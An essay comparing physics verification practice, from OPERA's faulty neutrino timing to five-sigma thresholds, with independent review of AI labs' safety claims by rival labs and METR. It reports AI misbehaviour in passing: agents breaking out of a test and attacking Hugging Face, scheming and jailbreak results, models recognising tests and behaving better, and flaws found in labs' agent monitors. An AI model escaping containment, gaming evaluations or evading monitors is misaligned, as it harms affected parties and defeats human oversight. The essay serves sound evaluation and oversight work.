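CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) announced on 23 September that neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, and asked for independent measurements. Many physicists suspected that the long proton pulses had caused the anomaly, so CERN ran a beam with 3-nanosecond pulses for about two weeks that autumn. OPERA could then match each neutrino to the pulse that made it. It recorded 20 usable neutrinos, which also seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early.

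Other groups within OPERA had also repeated the statistical analysis by then. Reich reported in *Neutrino Experiment Replicates Faster-Than-Light Finding* that most of the members who had refused to sign now agreed to. Hagner said they had "gained much more confidence", though she still wanted the timing checked with another part of the detector. On 17 November the collaboration sent its paper to a journal.

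These were good checks, and they correctly showed that the pulses and the statistics were fine. But both checks relied on the same underground clock, which was wrong.

### A loose cable and a fast clock

A GPS receiver above ground sent OPERA the time as flashes of light through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre. Underground, a circuit turned each flash into a voltage, and the master clock registered the flash when the voltage reached a certain level. Someone had not connected the fibre properly, so less light reached the circuit. The voltage rose more slowly, and the clock registered each flash about 73 nanoseconds late. Since the clock was running behind, every neutrino appeared to arrive early.

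OPERA had measured the fibre's delay in 2006 and 2007 and got the same answer by two methods. It didn't measure the delay again until December 2011, after the announcement and the repeat. The new result differed from the earlier ones, and OPERA took until mid-February to trace the difference to the connection.

The investigation also found an error in the opposite direction. The clock's oscillator ran slightly fast, gaining 124 nanoseconds per second between resets, which came every 0.6 seconds. This made the neutrinos look late, by an amount that depended on when in the cycle they arrived, and partly hid the effect of the cable. After correcting both errors, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light.

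Commissariat (2012) suggests in *Have superluminal claims been put to rest?* that if the cable had been the only fault, the effect would have been larger and the physicists might have found it implausible. This is possible, but they were prepared to publish an effect of 60 nanoseconds, so they would probably have published one of 80 nanoseconds too.

The OPERA team apparently took so long to measure the fibre again because it was busy with higher-level questions. The physicist Strassler noted that between September and November it concentrated on questions such as whether its data analysis and its calculations with relativity were right, which are natural things to ask about a result that contradicts Einstein. The team also compared data from different years, from day and night, and from different seasons, and found no significant differences, but a cable that was loose throughout would not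 have caused any.

### The checks that worked

Two other experiments at Gran Sasso helped to settle the matter, and both had timing equipment of their own.

ICARUS recorded seven neutrinos from the special beam during the same weeks as OPERA's repeat. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* that the neutrinos arrived within 0.3 nanoseconds of the time expected for light, with uncertainties of 4.9 and 9.0 nanoseconds. So two detectors in the same underground laboratory timed neutrinos from the same beam and got results about 60 nanoseconds apart.

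ICARUS's timing was only partly independent of OPERA's, although CERN described it as independent. Both experiments used the same beam, the same GPS link and the same surveyors' work on the distance. If one of these had been wrong, ICARUS's result would probably have been wrong too. But ICARUS had its own detector and electronics, and that December its physicists had measured the delay in their own fibre connection, which happened to be the part of the timing system where OPERA had its main error.

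The other check used LVD, a detector about 160 metres from OPERA. Muons from cosmic rays sometimes arrive almost horizontally through a thin part of the mountain and cross both detectors. The time between the two hits should stay about the same. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, examined 306 of these muons and found that the gap had grown by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds around August 2008. The gap returned to normal when OPERA's technicians reconnected the fibre. All the neutrino data came from the period in between. This method didn't require CERN's beam or a measurement of the 730 kilometres.

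The table compares the four checks.

| Check | What was separate | What it shared with the first measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other OPERA groups repeat the statistics | The people | The data and all the equipment | Agreed with the first result |
| OPERA uses short pulses | The beam's pulses and the way of matching neutrinos to them | GPS link, fibre, master clock and detector | About 60 ns early |
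| ICARUS times the same beam | Detector, fibre connection and electronics | GPS link and survey | Speed of light |
| LVD and OPERA compare muons | LVD's detector and timing; no neutrinos needed | OPERA's fibre and clock, which were being tested | OPERA's timing had shifted by 73 ns |

In May 2012 CERN provided short pulses again, and four experiments at Gran Sasso, including a repaired OPERA, found that neutrinos travel at the speed of light. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reports that the travel times of 25 neutrinos differed from light's by an average of 0.10 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.67 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 2.39.

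By then OPERA's leaders, Ereditato and the physics coordinator Dario Autiero, had resigned after representatives of the member institutes held votes of no confidence in them in late March. According to Reich (2012), in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*, the motions won a majority but not the two-thirds needed to remove them.

Ereditato still thought it had been right to publish an uncomfortable result and let others examine it. This view has some merit, since the announcement led other experiments to make their own measurements. But later events better supported Hagner's point. The outsiders who read the paper and wrote to OPERA with suggestions couldn't test its fibre, and OPERA's own members found the fault with a method they had already used in 2006. Within three months of the announcement, they noticed that the delay had changed, and the dissenters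 had been willing to wait at least that long.

The dissenters weren't right about everything. Repeating the statistical analysis found no error. Timing the neutrinos with another part of the detector might not have found one either, because both parts took their time from the same master clock. That check would have worked only if the physicists had also remeasured the fibre.

### Separate teams and separate equipment

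If two teams each miss 20% of the faults in an experiment, and their misses are independent, together they will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

Now suppose that half of all faults are in equipment that both teams use and neither examines. They will miss all of these, as well as 4% of the rest:

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.04) = 0.52

Together the two teams miss 52% of the faults. One team would have missed 60%, so the second hardly helps, and a third would only lower the figure to 50.4%. Having someone examine the shared equipment would help far more. Even if that person also missed 20% of its faults, the total missed would fall to 12%.

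These percentages are made up, and nobody knows the real ones for any experiment. The 4% is optimistic, because teams in the same field tend to make similar mistakes. If the second team missed half of the faults the first missed, instead of a fifth, 10% of all faults would get past both teams, even if they shared no equipment.

LIGO is in a better position than OPERA was because it has two detectors in different US states, and a loose cable in one wouldn't produce a matching signal in the other. But both detectors rely on GPS for the time and use similar control software, so code set to run at a particular moment could affect both at once. The Detection Committee paid special attention to this risk.

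Separate equipment doesn't have to be expensive. OPERA and LVD were already recording the muons that later exposed the fault. By the end of 2010 they had recorded 55 muons from before the timing shifted and 135 from after, probably enough to reveal the problem nine months before the announcement. But the physicists had originally compared the two detectors' records to look for large cosmic-ray showers, and nobody had yet used those records to check the clock.

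## Who can independently check an AI lab's safety claim?

OPERA's second measurement agreed with its first because both relied on the same faulty clock. A second opinion on an AI model can fail in the same way if the reviewers rely on the lab's own test scores. Since 2025, rival labs, the nonprofit METR and the labs' own internal reviewers have checked safety claims. They differed a lot in what they could see, what they had to rely on the lab for, and whether they could publish a disagreement.

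### Labs testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) described this as the first major exercise of its kind. Both companies tested models that customers were already using. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

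Both labs relaxed some of the safeguards surrounding their models, because these would have interfered with the tests. Otherwise OpenAI used the public API, the connection that outside programmers pay to use. Its testers could read the Claude models' written reasoning, but they saw little else that a customer couldn't. They found that:

- Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on a test of whether users could trick them into revealing a password.
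- The Claude models were best at sticking to a developer's standing instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, slightly ahead of o3.
- They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.
- On hard factual questions without web access, they refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.
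- Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least. Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before acting than when it couldn't.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, which summarizes Anthropic's side, reports that no model was egregiously misaligned and that o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with harmful requests more readily than comparable Claude models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that this cooperation included detailed instructions for making drugs.

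Each lab praised something in its rival's models, so neither seems to have set out to embarrass the other. But readers can't tell whether the labs were being fair or polite, because two labs going easy on each other might have published much the same thing.

OpenAI was open about the weaknesses of its tests. Its automatic grader made mistakes, and once OpenAI accounted for them, the Claude models did about as well as o3 in one jailbreak scenario. For the test of standing instructions, human testers had found the trickiest conversations by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to the others. Claude may have different weak points that those conversations never touched, so its good score is weaker evidence than it seems. Similarly, if CMS wrote a program to look for the known faults of its own detector and ran it on data from ATLAS, the program could miss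 faults specific to the ATLAS detector.

OpenAI also left out one group of tests because the two companies structure their instructions to models differently, and it warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched a newer model, GPT-5.

The main benefit was probably that the two labs had thought of different tests. OpenAI found that many of Anthropic's tests resembled its own, but some covered subjects it hadn't concentrated on, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". A second team with its own tests can notice things the first team never looked for, without seeing any secrets.

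### Outsiders who read the lab's argument

METR often checks whether a lab's evidence supports its safety argument. For example, Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews them.

The first of these reviews was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, along with other material. METR said at the time that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

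In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed both the version dated 11 February and a revised version it received on 3 March, and published both reviews with a list of the differences. METR (2026) also promised to update its review if Anthropic's public version changed in any way that affected METR's opinion. CMS authors freeze their documentation before approval for a similar reason. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

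METR was more critical in May. It publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research (METR, 2026). One problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

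METR still depended on what Anthropic chose to provide. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, and did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

The arrangement was weaker still when METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Anthropic supplied most of the evidence: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, although METR (2026) says that METR approved the final text. Such a summary is useful, but it is closer to an expert reading of the lab's results than to a second measurement.

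### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

METR saw far more that autumn, when it studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. This acceleration matters for safety because labs may have less time to prepare for each new model if AI helps build it. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people work on the estimate for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. It interviewed about 15 of Anthropic's staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR also received data on the training of Anthropic's models, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one.

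Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The public part of their evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

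That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR therefore repeated the calculation with different assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed, and got answers from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Reworking a lab's data like this shows readers how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices, but it can't reveal a fault in the data.

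METR compared the public and private versions of an Anthropic document. In the public version, Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was only just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

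The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, but it understated the acceleration by leaving out how close that guess was to the early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR also thought they might plausibly have crossed that threshold already. Testing the models would not have exposed the difference in wording, so someone had to be allowed to read the private report and talk about it.

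METR could discuss only some of what it saw for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

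Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive. Redactions don't always leave readers so dependent on the reviewer. Earlier in the year, METR had examined the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was able to state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions it noted, the labs had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

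We have at least one reason to trust METR's judgement in November. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not biased towards the answer it expected.

### Reviewers on the lab's payroll

Physicists would find it odd to look for outside reviewers, since their review committees consist of fellow members. AI labs have internal reviewers too. When Anthropic published its 2025 sabotage report, it released a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team alongside METR's. Both reviews endorsed the overall conclusion but criticised some of the reasoning and evidence.

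CMS reviewers and an AI lab's internal reviewers differ in who employs them. A CMS reviewer usually works for a university, which will keep paying their salary even if the paper's authors dislike the review. An AI lab pays its internal reviewers, can dismiss them, and often gives them shares that may lose value if a release is delayed. They can still do honest work, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes holding no equity in the company among its conditions for independence, which would rule out many of a lab's own staff.

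Who receives the review also matters. At Anthropic, the officer responsible for the safety policy is McCandlish, one of the founders. The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members help choose the board and have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that it hadn't done so for the August report. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway, by agreement with the company.

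Internal reviewers know the lab's systems best, but they can miss things that an outsider finds fairly quickly. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had done the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks. METR's *Updates* lists both exercises. They show that a few weeks of an outsider's time can be well worth it. They don't show that outsiders are better in general, because we can't tell from the lists of vulnerabilities how many the labs' own staff had already caught.

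### Faults that every checker could share

A second team adds little if it never examines the equipment it shares with the first. In AI safety research, that equipment includes the lab's models, tasks, graders and records, and each existing check uses at least some of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own tasks and graders, so a mistake in one lab's tests would not necessarily have affected the other's. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 was more vulnerable because any contamination of the 212 benchmarks would have directly affected its conclusions. If two evaluators separately run the same contaminated benchmark, they will get the same misleading score, and their agreement will seem to confirm it.

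Automatic graders are another likely source of shared mistakes. Two labs may each use an AI model to grade transcripts, and those models may have been trained on much the same text. If both tend to miss politely worded lies, a second grader won't help much. An evaluated model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could also mislead a rival lab, METR and the internal reviewers alike.

The hardest fault for a reviewer to notice is a lab's failure to hand over evidence. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private reports, but it had no way to check the private report for an experiment that nobody had mentioned. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, although METR got more access than it had expected.

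A lab can also narrow an investigation by choosing its scope. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. Many of the key events happened in that week, and the two groups wrote 91 pages about it, compared with 37 in OpenAI's own report. But if the cause was something OpenAI had done in May, for example, it would have fallen outside the period they were asked to investigate.

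In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that verifying labs' claims is premature. Most of the claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, she writes, and no lab's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She therefore thinks outside investigators should come up with their own hypotheses, test them and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they could judge the reasoning for themselves. This would also help them tell good evaluators from those who are friendly to the labs.

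Cotra seems right about many of today's claims. "Catastrophic risk is low," for example, is very hard to check. But a lab could make claims that are easier to check, such as that a particular model disables its monitoring in fewer than 1% of tasks of a particular kind. Physicists likewise ask a committee to check one measurement, with its uncertainty, rather than to confirm that a detector works well in general.

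### Should rivals check each other?

ATLAS and CMS make a strong case for having rivals check each other's claims, because each would like to find a mistake in the other's discovery and knows how to look for one. AI labs have similar skills, and few people outside them have trained a frontier model or have the tools to test one at scale. In 2025, two labs also found real faults in each other's models, so rivalry seems to produce useful checks at least some of the time.

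A rival might exaggerate, however. A lab that wants its competitor's customers could pick the most alarming transcript out of thousands and publish it just before a launch. The simplest remedy is for the two labs to agree on the tasks and scoring rule beforehand, and publish every result. The tested lab should see the findings early enough to point out mistakes, but shouldn't be able to change them.

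If I were a regulator, I would worry more about leniency than exaggeration, and leniency is harder to detect. Two labs that expect to test each other again next year both have a reason to be lenient, and both benefit if the public thinks AI is safe. Cotra makes the related point about standards that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but gain much less than a lab's employees from going faster.

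Labs could make it harder to trade favours by drawing lots, so that A tests B, B tests C and C tests A. With so few frontier labs, they might still return favours indirectly. Planting a flaw in some of the models a rival receives, as in the drills described earlier, would be a better safeguard. A lab that keeps missing fairly obvious flaws is either not very good at testing or not trying, so its approval is weak evidence that a model is safe.

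Trade secrets are a harder obstacle to overcome. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence so that other developers wouldn't see it, so it would hardly have shown the same evidence to OpenAI. Cotra says that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very hard, both socially and legally, and that attempts at a private programme for sharing evidence between labs have proved very difficult. Rivals can still test a model's behaviour without learning how the lab made it, and a secure enclave could protect the test questions and the model's weights. Rivals are much less suited to reading internal records, which is a job for someone who doesn't build frontier models.

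Such an outsider could also leak secrets, even by accident. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had mistakenly left exposed. They failed, and METR (2026) believes attackers got no sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. Labs' concern about leaks is fair, and one answer is for reviewers to work on the lab's own machines. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to its internal tools in October 2026, but kept its right to require redactions.

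This solves one problem but makes another slightly worse, because people who use a lab's computers and work among its staff depend on its goodwill. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it accepts free use of its models. It had also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive losing any one lab's help. But it can't study a lab's internal data without the lab's permission, and a lab that dislikes its conclusions can refuse to invite it back. In LIGO, the bylaws give members access to data, and the spokesperson can't withdraw that access because a member asks an awkward question.

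### What a real second analysis would need

Suppose a lab claims that its new model takes serious unauthorised actions in 0.5% of office tasks. A second team could write its own tasks and use its own grader, but if it got 3%, nobody would know why. It would learn much more by also swapping one part at a time. These figures are invented:

| | Lab's grader | Second team's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's tasks | 0.5% | 0.6% |
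| Second team's tasks | 2.8% | 3.0% |

Here the two graders nearly agree, so the difference must come from the tasks. The lab's tasks may have been too easy, or so artificial that the model recognised them as tests. If the second grader had found 3% on the lab's own transcripts, the lab's grading would have been the more likely cause. If all four figures were close to 0.5%, both teams could still be wrong about how the model behaves with real users, but they would have ruled out many ordinary mistakes.

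The second team should also write down its own answer before it sees the lab's, because an estimate is hard to ignore once you've seen it. CMS has two teams work separately and compare results afterwards, whereas METR received Anthropic's private estimates as part of its assessment.

To do all this, the second team would need:

- The model that the claim is about, even if the lab hasn't released it. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models. The team would also need some proof that the lab hadn't swapped the model for another.
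- A version without the outer safeguards and with its reasoning visible, unless the claim is about the safeguards.
- The lab's tasks, raw transcripts and grading instructions. Summary scores aren't enough, because nobody can regrade a score.
- A complete log of the evaluations the lab ran, including the ones it abandoned or left out of its report. Otherwise the lab could run ten tests and hand over the best three.
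- The freedom to write its own tasks and decide which dates and systems to examine.
- Enough time before the release. Ten working days might be enough to repeat a few tests, but the half person-year that METR spent on one question is probably more realistic for a difficult claim.
- The right to publish its conclusions without the lab's approval, and to say what the lab made it leave out.

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has pointed out that evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as access. Another team should be able to take the evaluators' tasks and instructions and get roughly the same answer. METR and Redwood published an appendix on their methods for the Hugging Face investigation but didn't share their code or prompts, so outsiders could follow their reasoning more easily than repeat the work.

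Some evidence will still have to stay secret. When it does, at least one person besides the evaluator, also with no stake in the lab, should read the redacted material and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion. Otherwise the public has to trust a single evaluator instead of the lab, and nobody can catch that evaluator's mistakes.

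## How strong must the evidence be before a claim is made?

Reviewers can agree on every number in a result and still disagree about whether it is strong enough to announce. Particle physicists customarily require five sigma to claim a discovery, which means that background alone would produce an excess at least that large about once in 3.5 million tries. AI labs have no equivalent rule. Most of their reassuring safety claims would need a different rule from the one for discoveries, because the claim is that testers looked for a danger and didn't find it.

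### Why physicists wait for five sigma

In the 1960s, physicists searched for new particles by looking for bumps in graphs, and they announced many that nobody could find again. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the five-sigma threshold to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Each year, chance alone would make hundreds of these reach three sigma and several reach four, but it would produce a five-sigma bump only about once every 35 years.

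Physicists were also poor at judging whether a bump in a graph was significant. Luis Alvarez, who suggested the blind test for fractional charges, described a program called GAME that hid a physicist's real graph among a hundred fakes, all simulated from a smooth curve. The first person to use it judged two of the fakes significant and dismissed every other graph, including the real one.

A high threshold also allows for mistakes in the stated uncertainty. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* points out that if physicists have underestimated the main source of error by a factor of two, a four-sigma effect is really a two-sigma one. Experiments also compete for credit, and without a common standard it would go to those with the lowest standards, according to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020).

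A five-sigma threshold gives little protection against a large experimental error. OPERA reported faster-than-light neutrinos at six sigma, and the main cause was a loose cable. The probability attached to five sigma, 1 in 3.5 million, is also hard to take literally. Statisticians mock it because nobody knows the shape of a probability distribution that far from its centre. It is probably better to treat the threshold as a wide safety margin.

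*Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) calls a single margin "far too blunt a tool" and suggests different levels for different searches. Physicists already do this informally. They often accept three sigma as evidence of a process that established theory predicts, since they would be surprised if it didn't exist.

### The correction for looking in many places

If one test has a probability p of giving a false alarm, then N independent tests will give at least one false alarm with probability

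1 − (1 − p)^N

If a physicist runs 100 independent tests, each with a 0.1% chance of a false positive, the chance of getting at least one false positive is about 9.5%. To keep that overall chance at 0.1%, the physicist would have to set the threshold for each test at about 0.001%.

Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Their tests are rarely independent, because searches for a bump at nearby masses share many of the same events, so they often work out the correction by simulation. They create many fake datasets with no signal, run the whole search on each, and count how often the biggest bump anywhere is at least as big as the one in the real data. That frequency gives the global significance. The local significance is the uncorrected figure for the place where the bump appeared.

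A result's global significance can be much lower than its local significance. *Search for a narrow resonance* (2026) reports that the biggest bump in a CMS search for light particles had a local significance of 3.5 sigma but a global significance of only 1.9. The Higgs boson signal that ATLAS announced in 2012 had a local significance of 5.9 sigma and a global significance of 5.1, so the discovery didn't depend on which figure people used.

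It isn't obvious how much searching to correct for. A graduate student might count only the masses in one graph, while the head of the experiment could count every graph the collaboration made that year. Physicists normally correct only for the search they are publishing and rely on the five-sigma margin to cover the rest. Grosso and colleagues want authors to state what they counted and to apply the five-sigma threshold after the correction instead of before it.

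### The bump at 750 GeV

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported more photon pairs than expected near a combined mass of 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs boson. The decay of a new particle could have produced the extra pairs.

ATLAS's *Search for resonances in diphoton events* (2016) reports a local significance of up to 3.9 sigma and a global significance of 2.1 sigma. Background alone would produce a bump that large at that particular mass about once in 21,000 tries, but it would produce one somewhere in the mass range ATLAS searched about once in 56. CMS had 3.4 sigma locally and 1.6 globally after combining its new data with older data, according to *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015).

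Neither detector's global significance was remarkable, but both had found a bump at nearly the same mass. Once ATLAS had reported its bump near 750 GeV, it seemed unfair to discount the CMS result for all the other masses where a bump might have appeared. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) put the combined global significance above three sigma and called this "strong evidence for new physics".

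ATLAS then collected nearly four times as much data in 2016 and found no significant excess there, as *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (2016) reports. The CMS bump also disappeared, according to *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019).

The threshold worked here. Neither result had reached five sigma, so both experiments took more data instead of claiming a discovery. Rosenfeld had said that a smaller bump was "only a call for a repeat of the experiment". The threshold still allowed the collaborations to show everyone the bump while they were unsure about it.

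### When testers find nothing

A lab that finds no dangerous behaviour in its tests can justifiably report only an upper limit on how often such behaviour occurs, much as physicists report an upper limit when they search for a particle and don't find it.

If a model fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small failure rates, that is about 3/n, so 300 trials without a failure give an upper limit of 1%, and an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 such trials.

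Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a clinical trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. One failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so a lab with one failure in 300 trials can claim only that the rate is below 1.6%.

Even a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 conversations may not be very reassuring, because a model that has a million conversations a day could fail in 100 of them without exceeding that limit.

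*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass a test with no failures. Kaur works for a security company, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The first two columns match the sizes of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
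|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The existing tests are good at ruling out common failures. If a model misbehaved once in 100 requests, AdvBench would almost certainly detect it. But a model that misbehaved once in 10,000 would nearly always pass, so passing is very weak evidence against failures that rare.

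The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, but many test questions are variations on one template. If 300 questions come in groups of ten and the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 160 independent questions. Kaur also describes a report on Anthropic's Claude 2, which says that the model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive one.

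A test in which a model never fails puts an upper limit on its failure rate only for questions like those in the test. The limit applies to real use only if the questions there are similar, and more trials of the same kind don't change this. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular test sets were over three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user requests. Those users were mostly ordinary people, though, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers write. The limit also doesn't hold for real use if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it would with real users.

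Physicists don't correct their upper limits for looking in many places. Grosso and colleagues explain that a particle can have only one mass, so however many masses a search rules out, it can be wrong about only one of them. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI, because a model can have many dangerous tendencies at once. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 different ways, each in 1% of the relevant tasks, and a lab runs 300 tasks for each. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 tests finds no misbehavior. Running 600 tasks for each, only twice as many, would bring that chance below 5%.

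Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of questions. If a team would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, an unsuccessful attack multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. The whole attack counts as one trial, however many prompts the team tries. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

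But the lab has to know that 90% figure, and it can learn it only by testing the team on models it knows are dangerous, such as models with planted flaws. Kaur says labs often build such models but hardly ever report how many of them their testers broke. Without that number, readers can't tell whether testers failed to break a model because it was safe or because the testers weren't very good.

### Choosing which scores to publish

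Readers can correct for many tests only if they know how many were run, and labs rarely tell them. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that measures models' popularity rather than their safety. Users compare answers from two unnamed models, and their votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there shortly before it released Llama 4. A company could test as many variants as the site had room for and publish only the score of the one it released.

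Publishing only the best-scoring variant can inflate a score even when the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model without telling the site they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The difference was within the margin of error, as LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out, but publishing the higher of two noisy scores still tends to overstate the model's performance. The best of 27 identical copies would score about two standard errors too high on average.

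The two sides disagree about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but report inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena said the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the site and several of the critics worked for Cohere, whose models compete on it. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies can still test private variants as of April 2026, but the site marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. Waiting for these votes is a good solution, and it resembles the way physicists check a bump with new data.

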